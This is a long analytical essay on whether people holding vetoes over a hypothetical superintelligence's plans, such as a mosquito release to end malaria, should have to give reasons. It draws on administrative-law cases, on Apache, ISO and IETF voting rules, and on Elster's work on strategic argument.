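British public authorities have no general duty to give reasons, but fairness may require them to do so in a particular case. The leading example is *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993, full text on BAILII). The Home Secretary decided how long people convicted of murder had to serve before they could be considered for release. He took advice from the judges but did not tell the prisoners what it was or why he sometimes departed from it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had to give them the substance of the advice and his own reasons.

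In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to a local council that had approved a large housing development in a protected landscape. The council's expert staff had advised it to allow fewer houses, but it rejected that advice without adequately explaining why. The court did not accept the council's argument that it could supply the reasons afterwards, noting that the council had not tried to do so in three years.

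Courts can also draw conclusions from an official's silence. In *Padfield* (1968), milk producers challenged a minister who refused to refer their complaint to a committee. According to Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, a collection of case summaries, the House of Lords held that if all the apparent reasons favour one course and a minister takes another without explanation, a court may infer that he has no good reason. South Africa's Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 goes further and generally requires a reviewing court to presume that an official who fails to give adequate reasons had no good reason, unless he proves otherwise.

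Nearly all the apparent reasons favour ending malaria, so a silent veto would fail both tests. It is fairly safe to infer from a minister's silence that he has no good reason, because he has staff to write his explanations and knows that a court may ask for them. The inference is much less safe with a private person, who may be silent because she is frightened or can't find the words.

The European Union has the broadest duty of the four. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, including legislation, to state the reasons they are based on. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the administration's duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. Under the charter, therefore, people can claim an explanation for themselves, in addition to its use to the courts.

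### What the duty is for

One purpose of requiring reasons is to improve decisions. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), described in the New Law Journal, the English Court of Appeal said that having to give reasons concentrates a judge's mind and makes the result more likely to rest on the evidence. Similarly, a veto-holder who has to write down why she is blocking a plan to end malaria may find that she has misread the plan.

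Reasons also make review possible. The UK Supreme Court saw this as a principal justification for the ruling in *Doody*, because a prisoner who knows only the length of his term can't tell whether the minister made a mistake. But a reviewer can find a mistake only if the power has limits. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), also summarized by Oxford University Press, a police authority dismissed its chief constable for unspecified negligence. It had to give reasons because the law allowed dismissal only on certain grounds, and it would have had no such duty if it could have dismissed him at will. Whoever designs a veto therefore has to decide what people may use it for before asking them to justify using it.

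A third purpose of giving reasons is to show respect for the person the decision affects. Lord Mustill, who gave the main judgment in *Doody*, described a prisoner who never meets the Home Secretary, has no dialogue with him and can't fathom how his mind works. For that prisoner, Mustill said, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." An explanation would treat the prisoner as someone the Home Secretary had to answer to, even though it would not shorten his sentence.

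Finally, reasons make decisions more consistent and help people plan. In the *Dover* case, the court cited an earlier judge's point that opponents of a development need to know why it was approved so that they can tell what the approval means for future applications. Like a developer whose application is refused, a superintelligence that proposes to end malaria can revise its plan. If it knows that the ecologist fears a gene that spreads, it can offer one that dies out. Consistency matters less for a private person, who may change her mind about mosquitoes without wronging anyone, than for a council, which should treat similar developments alike.

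### Relevant and rational, or acceptable to all?

None of these courts asks whether everyone could accept a reason. The State Farm test is weaker because it allows honest disagreement. Two agencies could draw opposite conclusions from the same seatbelt study, and both could pass. Administrative law therefore provides little support for the shareability standard.

Even so, a relevance test can exclude as many people as a shareability standard. Lawyers can apply a relevance test without arguing about values only because a legislature has already decided which values count. Congress had made safety the main purpose of the law on car design, so the road safety agency could not have cited the ugliness of airbags as a reason to drop the airbag rule. Nobody has passed a law specifying which considerations are relevant to changing the world's mosquitoes. If the drafters of a veto listed only health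 and ecology, the religious objector would lose however carefully she reasoned, but she would probably win if they added "the sanctity of living things".

How much an official must explain also depends on the kind of decision. In *State Farm*, the US Supreme Court said that dropping an existing rule may call for more explanation than declining to make one. A veto resembles declining to act, because it leaves the mosquitoes as they are. By that analogy, the objector could give a fairly short explanation. She would need to give a fuller one if she wanted to stop a malaria programme that was already working, since people would by then depend on it.

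### When the stated reason is a pretext

An official may give a relevant and rational reason that had nothing to do with his decision, as in the US Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask people about their citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

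Internal documents weakened the Secretary's case. He had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get two other offices to request the question, but failed. The Justice Department requested it only after the Secretary had personally contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the department's letter. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

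The Court accepted that the Secretary could lawfully have added the question and that his choice was reasonable on the evidence. It still sent the decision back, because the only reason he had given seemed contrived. Courts require explanations so that they and the public can examine the real grounds for a decision, and invented reasons defeat that purpose.

This rule is narrower than the sincerity standard. The US Supreme Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, and that politics routinely influences policy. If the spiteful objector copies the ecologist's argument about birds and fish but does not care about the animals, his reason is contrived and he fails the test. If he is somewhat worried about the birds, he may pass, even though he mostly wants people to go on suffering.

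Proving a pretext was also very hard. The parties added more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record, and lawyers questioned officials under oath. Judges normally allow that kind of inquiry only after a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented from this part of the ruling, said the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents can easily allege bad motives and that courts could face endless disputes over evidence.

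His warning applies even more strongly to vetoes. A government department leaves memos and emails, but most people decide what they think about mosquitoes without writing anything down. A panel could search an objector's private messages or question her friends, but that would expose eight billion potential objectors to more intrusive investigation than American courts usually impose on a government. Without such searches and questioning, a careful liar with no accomplices would be fairly safe from detection.

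### Good reasons mixed with bad ones

People often have several motives, and some of them may be improper. Private landlords face this problem in England and Wales, where the Landlord and Tenant Act 1988 covers many leases that a tenant may transfer only with the landlord's consent. If the lease says that he may not unreasonably withhold consent, he must answer within a reasonable time, give written reasons for a refusal and show that the refusal was reasonable. Suppose he turns down a new tenant because she has a history of unpaid rent and because he dislikes her politics. A judge could approach his refusal in at least three ways:

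- Reject it because one of his motives was bad.
- Accept it because he had a good reason, whatever moved him.
- Ask whether he would have refused for the good reason alone.

Public-law cases take different approaches to officials' motives. In *Venables and Thompson* (1998), according to Oxford University Press, the House of Lords upheld the quashing of a 15-year minimum term for two young people convicted of murder, partly because the Home Secretary had considered a media outcry that was irrelevant to the sentence. The American ruling on the census allows officials to have political motives alongside their stated reasons. Part of the difference is that the Home Secretary was not allowed to consider the outcry, whereas political priorities are a normal part of making policy.

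The best test for vetoes is whether the person would have refused even without the improper motive. It resembles the test that separates a sincere dissenter from an extortionist, and the beekeeper who would also like compensation for her hives would pass it. Rejecting every mixed motive would disqualify her, along with anyone who dislikes the superintelligence and also has a good argument against its plan. Accepting any good reason would allow the extortionist's veto once he could cite the ecologist's report. However, the first test requires a judge to work out what the objector would have done in circumstances that never arose, and she may not know herself.

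### Judgement that experts cannot break down

Some decision-makers say that they have no reasons to give beyond their trained judgement. In *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), a dental college challenged the low rating that a funding body had given its research without explanation. The rating affected the college's grant. Mr Justice Sedley set out the benefits of giving reasons, including that it makes a decision-maker ask the right questions and may alert the other side to a legal flaw, but he ruled against the college.

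In his view, some decisions matter so much to the people they affect that fairness always requires reasons, and personal liberty is the usual example. Other decisions need reasons only if something about the case calls for them, such as a result that looks aberrant. He put the research rating in the second category and did not find it strange enough to need explaining. It also mattered that a group had made the judgement, since it could be artificial to write a single set of reasons for several people.

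Times Higher Education's *Judgement day for dentistry experts* criticized the law's protection of academic judgement. Courts would look at faulty procedure, but the judgement itself was almost impossible to challenge. The article argued that an unreasonable judgement cannot be just, so there must be a case for asking for the reasons. It also reported that the court had criticized the funding body's argument that a collective view cannot be broken down. An expert who cannot reduce her judgement to a formula may still be able to say which papers impressed her and which did not.

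A similar dispute arose in *Regina v The Joint Committee on Surgical Training ex parte Milner* (1994). A trainee surgeon complained that he had not seen his tutors' reports on his abilities. The court rejected the complaint because the reports were mostly opinion. He could have disagreed with them but "could not in any sensible way have corrected them". This reasoning seems too hasty, because a trainee who read the reports might have noticed that a tutor had confused him with someone else, or had watched him operate only once.

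These cases offer some support to objectors who can't fully explain themselves. A fisherman who has worked the same lake for forty years may be sure that the release will harm it without being able to say how he knows. If the law excuses a panel of professors from explaining a rating, it would be odd to demand a complete argument from him. But his veto affects a matter of life and death, and such decisions always call for reasons. The courts excused the funding body partly because less was at stake. A panel could ask him for something between no reasons and a complete argument, such as what he has seen on the lake and how often his past warnings came true.

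### People who owe no reasons

A competent adult in England may refuse medical treatment for an irrational reason or for none, even if she will die without it. Doctors may ask whether she has the mental capacity to decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, she has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. Under the act, an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. A doctor who thinks she is making a terrible mistake can try to persuade her, but he can't operate without her consent, however weak her reasons.

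When the law does allow forced treatment, the doctors must give reasons. In *Wooder* (2002), two doctors had agreed to give a patient an antipsychotic drug against his will, as mental health legislation allowed. The Court of Appeal held that he should be given the second doctor's reasons, unless disclosing them was likely to seriously harm his health. The judges thought he was entitled to them because control over one's own body is such an important interest.

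Voters have a different kind of freedom. They exercise power over other people, but in secret, which protects them from threats and makes their votes harder to buy. Each voter also has very little power, so a foolish vote seldom does harm.

| | Whose life does the decision mainly affect? | Can the person decide it alone? | Does the law demand reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refusing treatment | Her own | Yes | No |
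| Voter in a secret ballot | Everyone's | Almost never | No |
| Landlord refusing a new tenant | His own and the tenants' | Yes | Yes, where the 1988 Act applies |
| Home Secretary setting a prison term | The prisoner's | Yes | Yes |
| Objector blocking the mosquito plan | Everyone's | Yes | Not yet settled |

Like the patient, the objector has the final say, and like the voter, the objector makes a choice that affects everyone. But the patient can refuse only her own operation, and no voter can defeat a proposal that everyone else supports. The landlord and the Home Secretary are closer to the objector, since each can decide alone and someone else has to live with the result.

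Part of the argument for secret ballots still applies, however. If people learn that the ecologist's veto is the reason malaria continues, she may receive death threats. She could give her reasons to a panel in confidence, but then the mother of a child at risk would not learn why a stranger had blocked the plan. Publishing the reasons without the ecologist's name would help both of them, although an unusual argument can reveal who made it.

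### Is the duty the wrong way round?

The law protects individuals by making powerful institutions give reasons. The prisoner in *Doody* did not have to justify himself to the Home Secretary, and the patient in *Wooder* did not have to prove that his refusal was sensible. Requiring reasons for vetoes seems to reverse this, because one person facing a superintelligence would have to explain herself to it. She would have no staff or research budget. The superintelligence could probably produce a persuasive reply to anything she said, but a veto is supposed to protect her even when she can't win an argument.

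In one planning case, a judge feared that a duty to give reasons could deter public-spirited volunteers from serving on councils. The UK Supreme Court later replied in *Dover* that councillors already had to decide on rational grounds, so their reasons should be "capable of articulation" and stating them would not be unduly burdensome. This reply is less convincing for veto-holders, who have their power because they are alive. Councillors choose to stand for office and can ask expert staff for help.

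Defenders of the requirement can answer that a veto over other people's lives is itself public power. The objector is weak compared with the superintelligence, but distant and very powerful to the mother whose child may die because of the objector's decision. The law also imposes the duty on some private parties. Under the 1988 Act, even a landlord of modest means who rents out a single flat has to give reasons, because the tenant needs his consent.

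One group of cases weakens the mother's claim. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), according to Oxford University Press, a man applied to the British Boxing Board of Control for a manager's licence, and the board refused without giving reasons. The court distinguished between taking away something a person has and refusing something he has asked for, and held that an applicant had no right to reasons unless there was some sign of impropriety. The mother is asking for protection her child has never had, so an objector could say she is only an applicant. But a child's life is much more important than a boxing licence, and in the dental case Mr Justice Sedley accepted that some interests are so important that decisions affecting them always require reasons.

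The reply shows that the objector owes the mother an explanation, but not that the objector must defeat the superintelligence in a debate. The worry about unequal ability is a good argument against a demanding standard, and also an argument for making the superintelligence explain itself first. Lord Mustill said in *Doody* that a prisoner can't make a reasoned case against his term without knowing how the judges set it. Similarly, the ecologist can't say what is wrong with the release until she knows which species the superintelligence studied and what it assumed about the spread of the gene. If its explanation omitted birds and fish, it would fail the *State Farm* test, and she should not have to say anything more to keep the plan on hold.

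### Blocking for oneself and blocking for others

The cases of the patient and the landlord suggest that the rules for a veto should depend on whom it affects. If the superintelligence offers to vaccinate the religious objector, she should be able to refuse without giving a reason. Cederborg's rule protects much the same area by giving each person influence over which preferences about her an AI adopts. But if the objector wants to stop the superintelligence from vaccinating anyone else, she is deciding for them and should have to explain why.

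The mosquito release is harder to classify because it would affect everyone. The altered insects would fly through the religious objector's garden, so she could say that the superintelligence was doing something to her. Nearly every large plan affects everyone in some way, so this argument could turn almost any veto into a private matter.

A more useful test is whether the superintelligence could leave her out and still go ahead for the others. It can skip her when it hands out vaccines, so it should do that without asking for reasons. It may also be able to keep a local release away from her island. But it can't keep a gene that spreads through wild populations worldwide out of one garden, so she can avoid that release only by stopping it for everybody. Her veto would then decide what happens to the mother's child, and she would owe a reason.

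This test burdens people whom a plan would seriously harm. Suppose one man has a rare allergy and a bite from an altered mosquito would kill him. The superintelligence can't exempt him from a worldwide release, so he would have to give a reason to protect his own body, which no patient has to do when refusing treatment. This would be easy for him, because anyone can understand his reason and a doctor can confirm it. It would be much harder for someone who was equally certain that the release would harm her but had no test result to support her claim.

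## How have vetoes that require reasons worked in practice?

Some groups of programmers and engineers already let people block or hold up a decision only if they explain why. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees free software projects, gives individual developers a true veto. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) ignores a country's vote against a draft standard if the country gives no technical reason. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, expects its working groups to answer every objection but lets them go ahead afterwards. Because these groups mostly decide questions that someone can test, their experience is weak evidence about politics or the courts, where people may have more to gain from hiding their motives.

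### Apache's veto

Apache developers vote +1 for yes and −1 for no. In a vote on a change to a program's code, a −1 from a qualified voter is a veto. Nobody can overrule it, and it stands until the voter withdraws it. The proposer can drop the change, rewrite it, or leave it as an open issue.

The Apache Software Foundation requires a developer who vetoes a code change to give a technical justification, such as that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down. The rule is meant to stop people from using vetoes capriciously, and a veto without a justification "is invalid and has no weight". A developer who dislikes a change but can't rationally justify the feeling may vote −0.5 instead, to let colleagues know how she feels without stopping the change.

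In the malaria case, the ecologist's evidence about other insects would clearly count as a technical justification. The person who feels that the plan is wrong but can't say why would have to settle for −0.5. So would the religious objector, although she can explain her reason, because the sanctity of species is not a technical matter.

The veto is also narrow. It doesn't cover releases, the finished versions of a program that the public can download. A release needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against. According to Apache Incubator's *How decisions get made*, a training lesson for new projects, developers often think they can use a veto whenever they feel strongly. A serious objection to a release often leads the community to cancel the vote and fix the problem, but one person can't force this.

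### Who decides whether a justification is good enough?

Under the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary*, a project's management committee decides whether a veto's justification is valid if there is doubt. The committee for Apache Spark, a program that processes large amounts of data, faced this question in March 2025.

The dispute began with a setting whose name mistakenly included "databricks", the name of a company that sells products built on Spark. Developers corrected the name, but some users with existing data streams could then have had problems when they upgraded to version 4.0. One proposal was to add a little code to convert the old name to the new one. A committee member vetoed this. He preferred to tell users in the release notes that they had to upgrade to version 3.5.5 first, and he objected to maintaining the extra code.

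Mark Hamstra, another Spark developer, called a vote on whether the veto had a valid justification, to be decided by a simple majority of the committee. Talebzadeh (2025) joined the discussion and reproduced the main arguments in his message.

Hamstra thought that a valid justification had to identify significant harm. He expected the extra code to hurt no users, help those with data streams, and need hardly any maintenance. In his view, the objector was mostly expressing a preference for another solution, and a developer may not veto one option just because he prefers another. Gaus's test for a defeater relies on a similar distinction.

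Holden Karau voted to uphold the veto. She thought that an objection had to be valid but did not have to be substantial, and that it didn't matter how little the change would cost. The objector had also suggested other ways to solve the problem. Karau wanted the committee to err on the side of respecting the veto so people would see the process as fair, especially since a company's interests were involved.

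Some Apache developers had described a stricter test years earlier. On another project's mailing list, Jagielski (2011), one of the foundation's founders, agreed that an objector must give solid technical reasons that hold up in debate.

How much protection a veto gives depends on the test the committee uses to decide whether it is valid. Under Karau's test, the committee asks whether the objector has raised a genuine technical problem, and extra maintenance work might be enough. Under Hamstra's test, it also asks how serious the problem is, which is close to asking whether the change is a good idea. If a simple majority answers that question, people who want the change can remove a veto by calling the reason weak, and the rule that nobody may overrule a valid veto would protect very little.

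The same thing could happen to the ecologist. If everyone on Earth voted on whether her reason was valid, many would vote on whether they liked the plan instead of whether she had raised a relevant risk, since nearly all of them want malaria gone. She would need a judge who could uphold her veto because the risk was real, even if the judge thought it was worth taking.

### How the Spark dispute developed

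Participants then debated what should happen if the veto stood. On 17 March, Wenchen Fan proposed that version 4.0 undo the original correction, which would have restored the setting with the company's name in it. He argued that the correction had never achieved consensus either. The objector, Dongjoon (2025), replied that undoing it would break things for people already using the corrected name in version 3.5.5.

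Both sides could now claim to be protecting users from an unwanted change, because they disagreed about which version of the program was the default. A superintelligence could cause the same kind of dispute. Suppose it drains some marshes to control malaria, then proposes building ponds for the birds that lived there, and someone vetoes the ponds. The birds' defenders reply that nobody properly agreed to drain the marshes, so the superintelligence should flood them again. Even a good reason for vetoing the ponds would not settle whether the marshes should stay dry.

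The veto seems to have failed. In a draft report to the foundation's board in May, Apache Spark (2025) listed the proposal to keep the conversion code among votes that had "successfully passed". The report does not give a tally or explain what happened to the veto. The committee may have ruled it invalid, or the objector may have withdrawn it.

The dispute also threatened to delay version 4.0. Karau wrote that she was optimistic the committee could "unblock the release". Nobody can veto an Apache release, but a veto of a few lines of code can apparently still delay one. Limiting vetoes to small parts of a superintelligence's plan might therefore not prevent them from blocking the whole plan, if the rest depends on those parts.

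### Why a bad veto does limited damage at Apache

Software is easy to copy and change back, so a mistaken veto does less harm. Some Apache projects let developers change the code before colleagues review it. If someone then casts a valid veto, the developers must undo the change. This rule is sensible when undoing a change takes a few minutes, but it would be useless for the worldwide mosquito release, because nobody could recall the insects.

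Developers who lose an argument can also copy the program and work on their own version. The Apache Software Foundation calls this a revolution, and at least one of its projects has adopted the idea. The new version may later rejoin the main one, replace it, or be abandoned. A veto then stops the change in one version, but developers who want to try it can still do so in another. The closest equivalent for malaria is the local release, which would let willing countries go ahead without committing the rest of the world.

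Only the person who cast a veto can withdraw it, so a veto is harder to resolve when that person can't be reached. In the Apache Spark software project, the management committee therefore votes on what to do when a developer objects and can't be reached. If eight billion people each had a veto, some would die or lose contact soon after using it. Whoever drafts a reason requirement would have to decide whether a dead person's objection can keep a plan on hold after new evidence has resolved it.

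Apache also limits who can veto. Developers must first earn the right to change a program's code through good work on the project, and the people who judge their vetoes are colleagues they will deal with again. Apache Incubator teaches new projects that a developer who uses a veto to win an argument harms himself. That deters misuse in a small community where everyone can read the discussion. A stranger who blocks the mosquito plan once and never takes part in another decision has much less to lose.

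Requiring reasons seems to work less well when the decision is about people. Pierre Smits, an Apache contributor, complained about a guide that let a single veto keep a new developer out of a project. The person casting the veto had to give reasons and be prepared to defend them. Smits accepted vetoes over code because they protect its quality, but he thought people used vetoes over new members to force consensus in a certain direction.

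The Apache Incubator teaches that the formal veto does not apply to choosing people, although in practice one objection stops a nomination until the group has dealt with it. Smits gives no figures or examples, so his complaint is weak evidence of abuse. But a duty to give reasons might plausibly do less when a group is choosing people. Developers broadly agree about what makes code bad and can run the program to check, but they have no comparable test for whether someone would make a good colleague. The question of whether humanity should alter the world's mosquitoes includes both a part that scientists can test, how genes spread, and a part they can't, what people are entitled to do to other species.

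### When an unexplained "no" drops out of the count

ISO and its sister organization for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), let national standards bodies vote on draft standards. No country has a veto, but a large enough minority can block a draft. Under their committee rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a draft fails if fewer than two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, or if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

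A national body that votes against a draft must explain why in technical comments. If it makes none, the organizers leave its vote out of the count, as they do with abstentions.

This can change the result. Suppose that 40 participating members vote on a draft and nobody else does. Twenty-eight are in favour and 12 are against, so the draft has 70 per cent support. It still fails, because 30 per cent of the votes are against it. Now suppose that four of the 12 gave no technical comments. Only 36 votes count, and the shares become

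28 ÷ 36 ≈ 77.8 per cent in favour and 8 ÷ 36 ≈ 22.2 per cent against.

The draft passes, although nobody has changed their mind.

If a national body votes no and its comments aren't clearly technical, a committee official must contact it within two weeks of the end of the ballot. If the committee's leaders and the national body can't agree on whether the comments are technical, the question goes to the technical management board, which sits above the committee. Apache leaves the same question to the people running the project.

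The reasons ISO/IEC require also depend on the kind of document. For a technical report, which only provides information, they don't count negative votes that come without "any justification". That wording doesn't require a technical justification, so it is close to the bare-statement standard. For an international standard, which many people may later have to follow, the reasons must be technical. By the same logic, a superintelligence could accept a brief explanation from someone who blocks the publication of a map of malaria cases, and ask for more from someone who blocks the treatment of the disease.

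The reasons are useful even to the people who lose the vote. If a final draft fails, it goes back to the committee, which must reconsider it in light of its opponents' technical reasons. After the earlier enquiry ballot, committees must reply to every comment they received, and their report on the vote includes the comments and replies.

An objector can make this easier by explaining what would satisfy her. AAMI, an American association for medical technology, has a group that decides how to vote on ISO drafts, and its rules require members who vote no on anything except an administrative matter to give reasons. They should also include specific wording or actions that would resolve the objection. The ecologist could ask for an altered gene that dies out, and the religious objector could ask for a vaccine. The spiteful objector couldn't honestly propose any way to end malaria that he would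 accept, but he could ask for something impossible.

### Answering an objection without obeying it

Before a draft reaches an ISO ballot, the committee tries to reach a consensus. Its leaders must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. ISO/IEC state that such opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". Opposition counts as sustained only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. The leaders can record other objections, possibly including a lone dissenter's, and carry on.

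The IETF has a fuller version of this model that protects lone dissenters better. According to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), the IETF rejects voting and aims for "rough consensus". Full consensus would be better, but requiring it would let one stubborn person stop everything by repeating "No!" A working group therefore has to address every objection but doesn't have to do what the objector wants.

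Resnick advises the chair of a working group that is choosing a data format to ask whether anyone can't live with format A, and why. This separates choices that people merely dislike from choices that they think won't work. If she instead asks whether everyone is happy with format A, some people will object on technical grounds. If she then asks about format B, even more people may object on other technical grounds, and the group will seem deadlocked.

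The group then examines each objection. It may agree that the problem is real and change the design, or convince the objector that she can live with the design as it is. Sometimes it does neither. In Resnick's example, an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is much more elegant. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but it is untested, and they already have a lot of working code similar to X. They may choose X even if the engineer never agrees.

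Several safeguards stop this from turning into majority rule:

- The chair has to judge whether the group truly considered the objection, and whether the design still meets the technical requirements of the work.
- She can't reject an objection just because many people say it isn't valid.
- The objector should get a reasoned explanation of why the group won't do what she asked.
- She can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground.

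A hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the strength of an objection matters more than the number of people who support it.

An objection may still need an answer after the person who made it stops arguing. Resnick warns chairs about people who give up because they are too tired to argue. The chair may think they now agree, but nobody has answered their point. He also rejects deals in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, because that leaves the group with two unsolved problems. By Resnick's standard, if the ecologist got tired of arguing about birds and fish, the superintelligence would still have to deal with her evidence. Under Apache's rules, the change could go ahead as soon as she withdrew her objection.

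Resnick's account of the IETF is non-binding advice. It had the community's rough agreement, but he admits that many of the IETF's practices don't match it, and that the majority quite often wins without considering minority concerns. Even people who agree with the model in principle may find it easier to count how many people are on each side.

### What would happen to the mosquito plan?

If the superintelligence followed the IETF's model, the ecologist would present her evidence and someone would have to respond to it. The response might be a safer design, data showing that the gene can't spread to other insects, or an argument that the risk is real but small compared with the deaths from malaria. In the last case, she would get an explanation and could appeal, but she would have no veto, and the release could go ahead over her objection.

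The religious objector would fare worse. An IETF chair judges objections against the purpose of the group's work, and may consult its charter to determine that purpose. If the charter were to end malaria safely, the chair could reply that the sanctity of mosquitoes is irrelevant. That reply would explain the decision without engaging with her belief. A proper answer would have to address whether humans may remake a species, and she might reasonably think that no engineer has the authority to settle that.

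None of these organizations makes sincerity a condition of a valid veto. Apache's committee judges whether a justification is valid, not whether it was the developer's real reason, and Karau said she wasn't accusing anyone of malice. This makes sense for code, because a security hole is dangerous whatever the motives of the person who reports it. It also means that the spiteful objector would meet the requirement if he copied the ecologist's evidence.

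What he could do next depends on the model:

| | Apache code veto | ISO ballot | IETF rough consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must he state? | A technical justification | Technical comments | A technical objection |
| Who checks it? | The project's management committee | Committee officials, then the technical management board | The group's chair, then whoever hears an appeal |
| What if it fails? | The veto has no weight | The vote drops out of the count | The group goes ahead |
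| What if it is valid? | The change stops until he withdraws | His vote counts towards the share needed to block | The group must answer it, but may still go ahead |

With an Apache veto, he could refuse to withdraw after the superintelligence replaced the gene with one that dies out. The committee would then have to decide whether his justification was still valid for the new design. If it wasn't, he could find another problem and start again. Under the IETF's model, he could also keep raising problems, but each one would delay the release only until the group had properly considered it. That protects well against spite, but the ecologist would also lose the power to keep blocking the release, which she may need if the people who answer her are wrong.

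The IETF's model would also be easier to run with billions of people, because a group has to answer each objection only once, however many people raise it. Suppose the 8,000 sincere dissenters imagined earlier have only 50 different reasons among them. The superintelligence would need 50 good answers. Under a veto that nobody can overrule, it would need to satisfy all 8,000 people, because any one of them could stop the plan.

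## Can an extortionist pass the test?

Programmers can rarely make much money by blocking a line of code, but someone who could block the mosquito plan to end malaria might. A reason requirement for that veto therefore has to work against people who want to sell it. The argument that it would work is that an extortionist blocks the plan because he wants money. The mother of a child at risk could never accept "pay me" as a reason that counts for her too, so his veto fails if he has no other reason.

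This argument relies on the shareability standard. If the extortionist told the truth, he would pass the other three standards, because money really is his motive and anyone can understand why he would want it. The intelligibility standard would exclude him only if it required a reason against the plan itself, as Gaus's test for a defeater does.

If he lies, the results change:

| Standard | He says "pay me" | He borrows the ecologist's evidence |
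|---|---|---|
| Bare-statement | Passes | Passes |
| Sincerity | Passes | Fails if anyone can tell he is lying |
| Intelligibility | Passes, unless the reason must count against the plan | Fails if anyone can tell he doesn't care about birds or fish |
| Shareability | Fails | Passes |

A rule requiring reasons to be both sincere and shareable would exclude an extortionist whether he admitted his motive or lied about it, but excluding him for lying would require someone to detect the lie. The dispute over the American census showed how hard that is even with thousands of pages of internal documents.

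### Threats that became warnings

In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 essay, the political theorist Jon Elster studies how selfish people talk when others expect them to give reasons. He takes his examples from the Federal Convention, which drafted the US constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, and France's Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791. He distinguishes arguing, in which speakers claim that something is true or right, from bargaining, in which they make threats and promises. He assumes that everyone is rational and self-interested, which he admits is unrealistic, and asks why such people would bother to argue.

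An extortionist can restate a threat as a warning. A threat is about what the speaker will do, while a warning is about what will happen whatever he does. A union leader who says "we will strike" is making a threat. If he says he won't be able to stop his members from striking, he is giving a warning. The employer may suspect that the leader has more control than he admits, but can't be sure, because the leader probably knows the members' mood better.

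At Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small states would find a foreign ally. He added that he wasn't trying to intimidate anyone and was only describing a natural consequence. A few days later, Gouverneur Morris replied that the country had to unite, and that the sword would unite it if persuasion didn't. Bedford then said he had never meant that the small states would ask for foreign help, only that foreign powers might see an advantage in offering it. Another delegate defended Morris in a similar way, saying he had only described what anarchy would probably lead to.

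In July 1789, the king was gathering troops around Versailles, where the French Assembly was meeting. One of its members, the Comte de Mirabeau, said the soldiers might forget their contract and remember that nature had made them men. He phrased this as a prediction, but Elster thinks nobody could have missed the threat. Elster adds that Mirabeau may have made the prediction come true by announcing it.

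An extortionist could use the same method. Instead of demanding a bribe, he could say that people in his valley distrust the plan and will burn down the insect hatcheries unless they get a hospital, which his own company would build. Anyone could accept the risk of arson as a reason. If the panel sent investigators, they might find that people in the valley really were angry, because he had spent the previous month spreading rumours there.

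Elster doubts that warnings make outcomes fairer, because they shift power towards people who have a suitable warning to give. The union leader can warn about his angry members, but the employer can't pretend that a lockout is beyond his control. Similarly, an extortionist with a crowd behind him would have an advantage over an ecologist who works alone. Stirring up a crowd is also dangerous, because the person who does it may be unable to calm it down.

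### Interests that became principles

Selfish speakers also restate their interests as principles. Elster's example is Yale in the 1920s, which wanted to admit fewer Jewish students. After a scandal at Harvard, Yale's officials didn't want an open quota, so they adopted a policy of geographic diversity that reduced admissions from the New York area. The policy looked impartial because it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken.

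A principle that fits the speaker's interest too closely arouses suspicion. For example, rich people might propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, and say that everyone will benefit in the end. Elster argues that they would do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor. To disguise their self-interest, they give up part of what they wanted, and poorer people gain from it. He calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" and thinks that even insincere argument tends to produce fairer decisions than open bargaining, though he admits that this is speculative.

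The Philadelphia convention also shows what can happen without that restraint. Behind closed doors, delegates from the slave states barely tried to argue that slavery was right. They threatened to leave the Union and pointed out that a constitution hostile to slavery might never be ratified, and they got their way. Elster thinks they might have had to be more careful if the debates had been public.

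Having to argue restrains people less when they hold a veto. A speaker in an assembly moderates his demands because he needs other people's votes, but a veto-holder can stop the whole plan by satisfying only whoever judges his reason.

The reason he gives still constrains him. If he borrows the ecologist's argument, the superintelligence can switch to a gene that dies out. He must then lift his veto without being paid or raise another objection, which will look suspicious. If he borrows the religious objector's belief, no redesign will satisfy it, but he will struggle to explain why a large sum of money makes it acceptable to remake a species. His best option is a reason that only money can satisfy but that doesn't sound greedy. For instance, he could demand a fund to protect wetlands, with himself as its well-paid director. The fund might help some birds, and like Yale's policy, it would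 fit his interest loosely enough to look impartial.

A borrowed principle can also restrain a speaker by committing him to apply it consistently. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* quotes a later article in which Elster says that people who choose their principles "à la carte" often seem insincere. This is a problem for a politician who has to speak on another subject next month, but much less of one for an extortionist who uses his veto only once.

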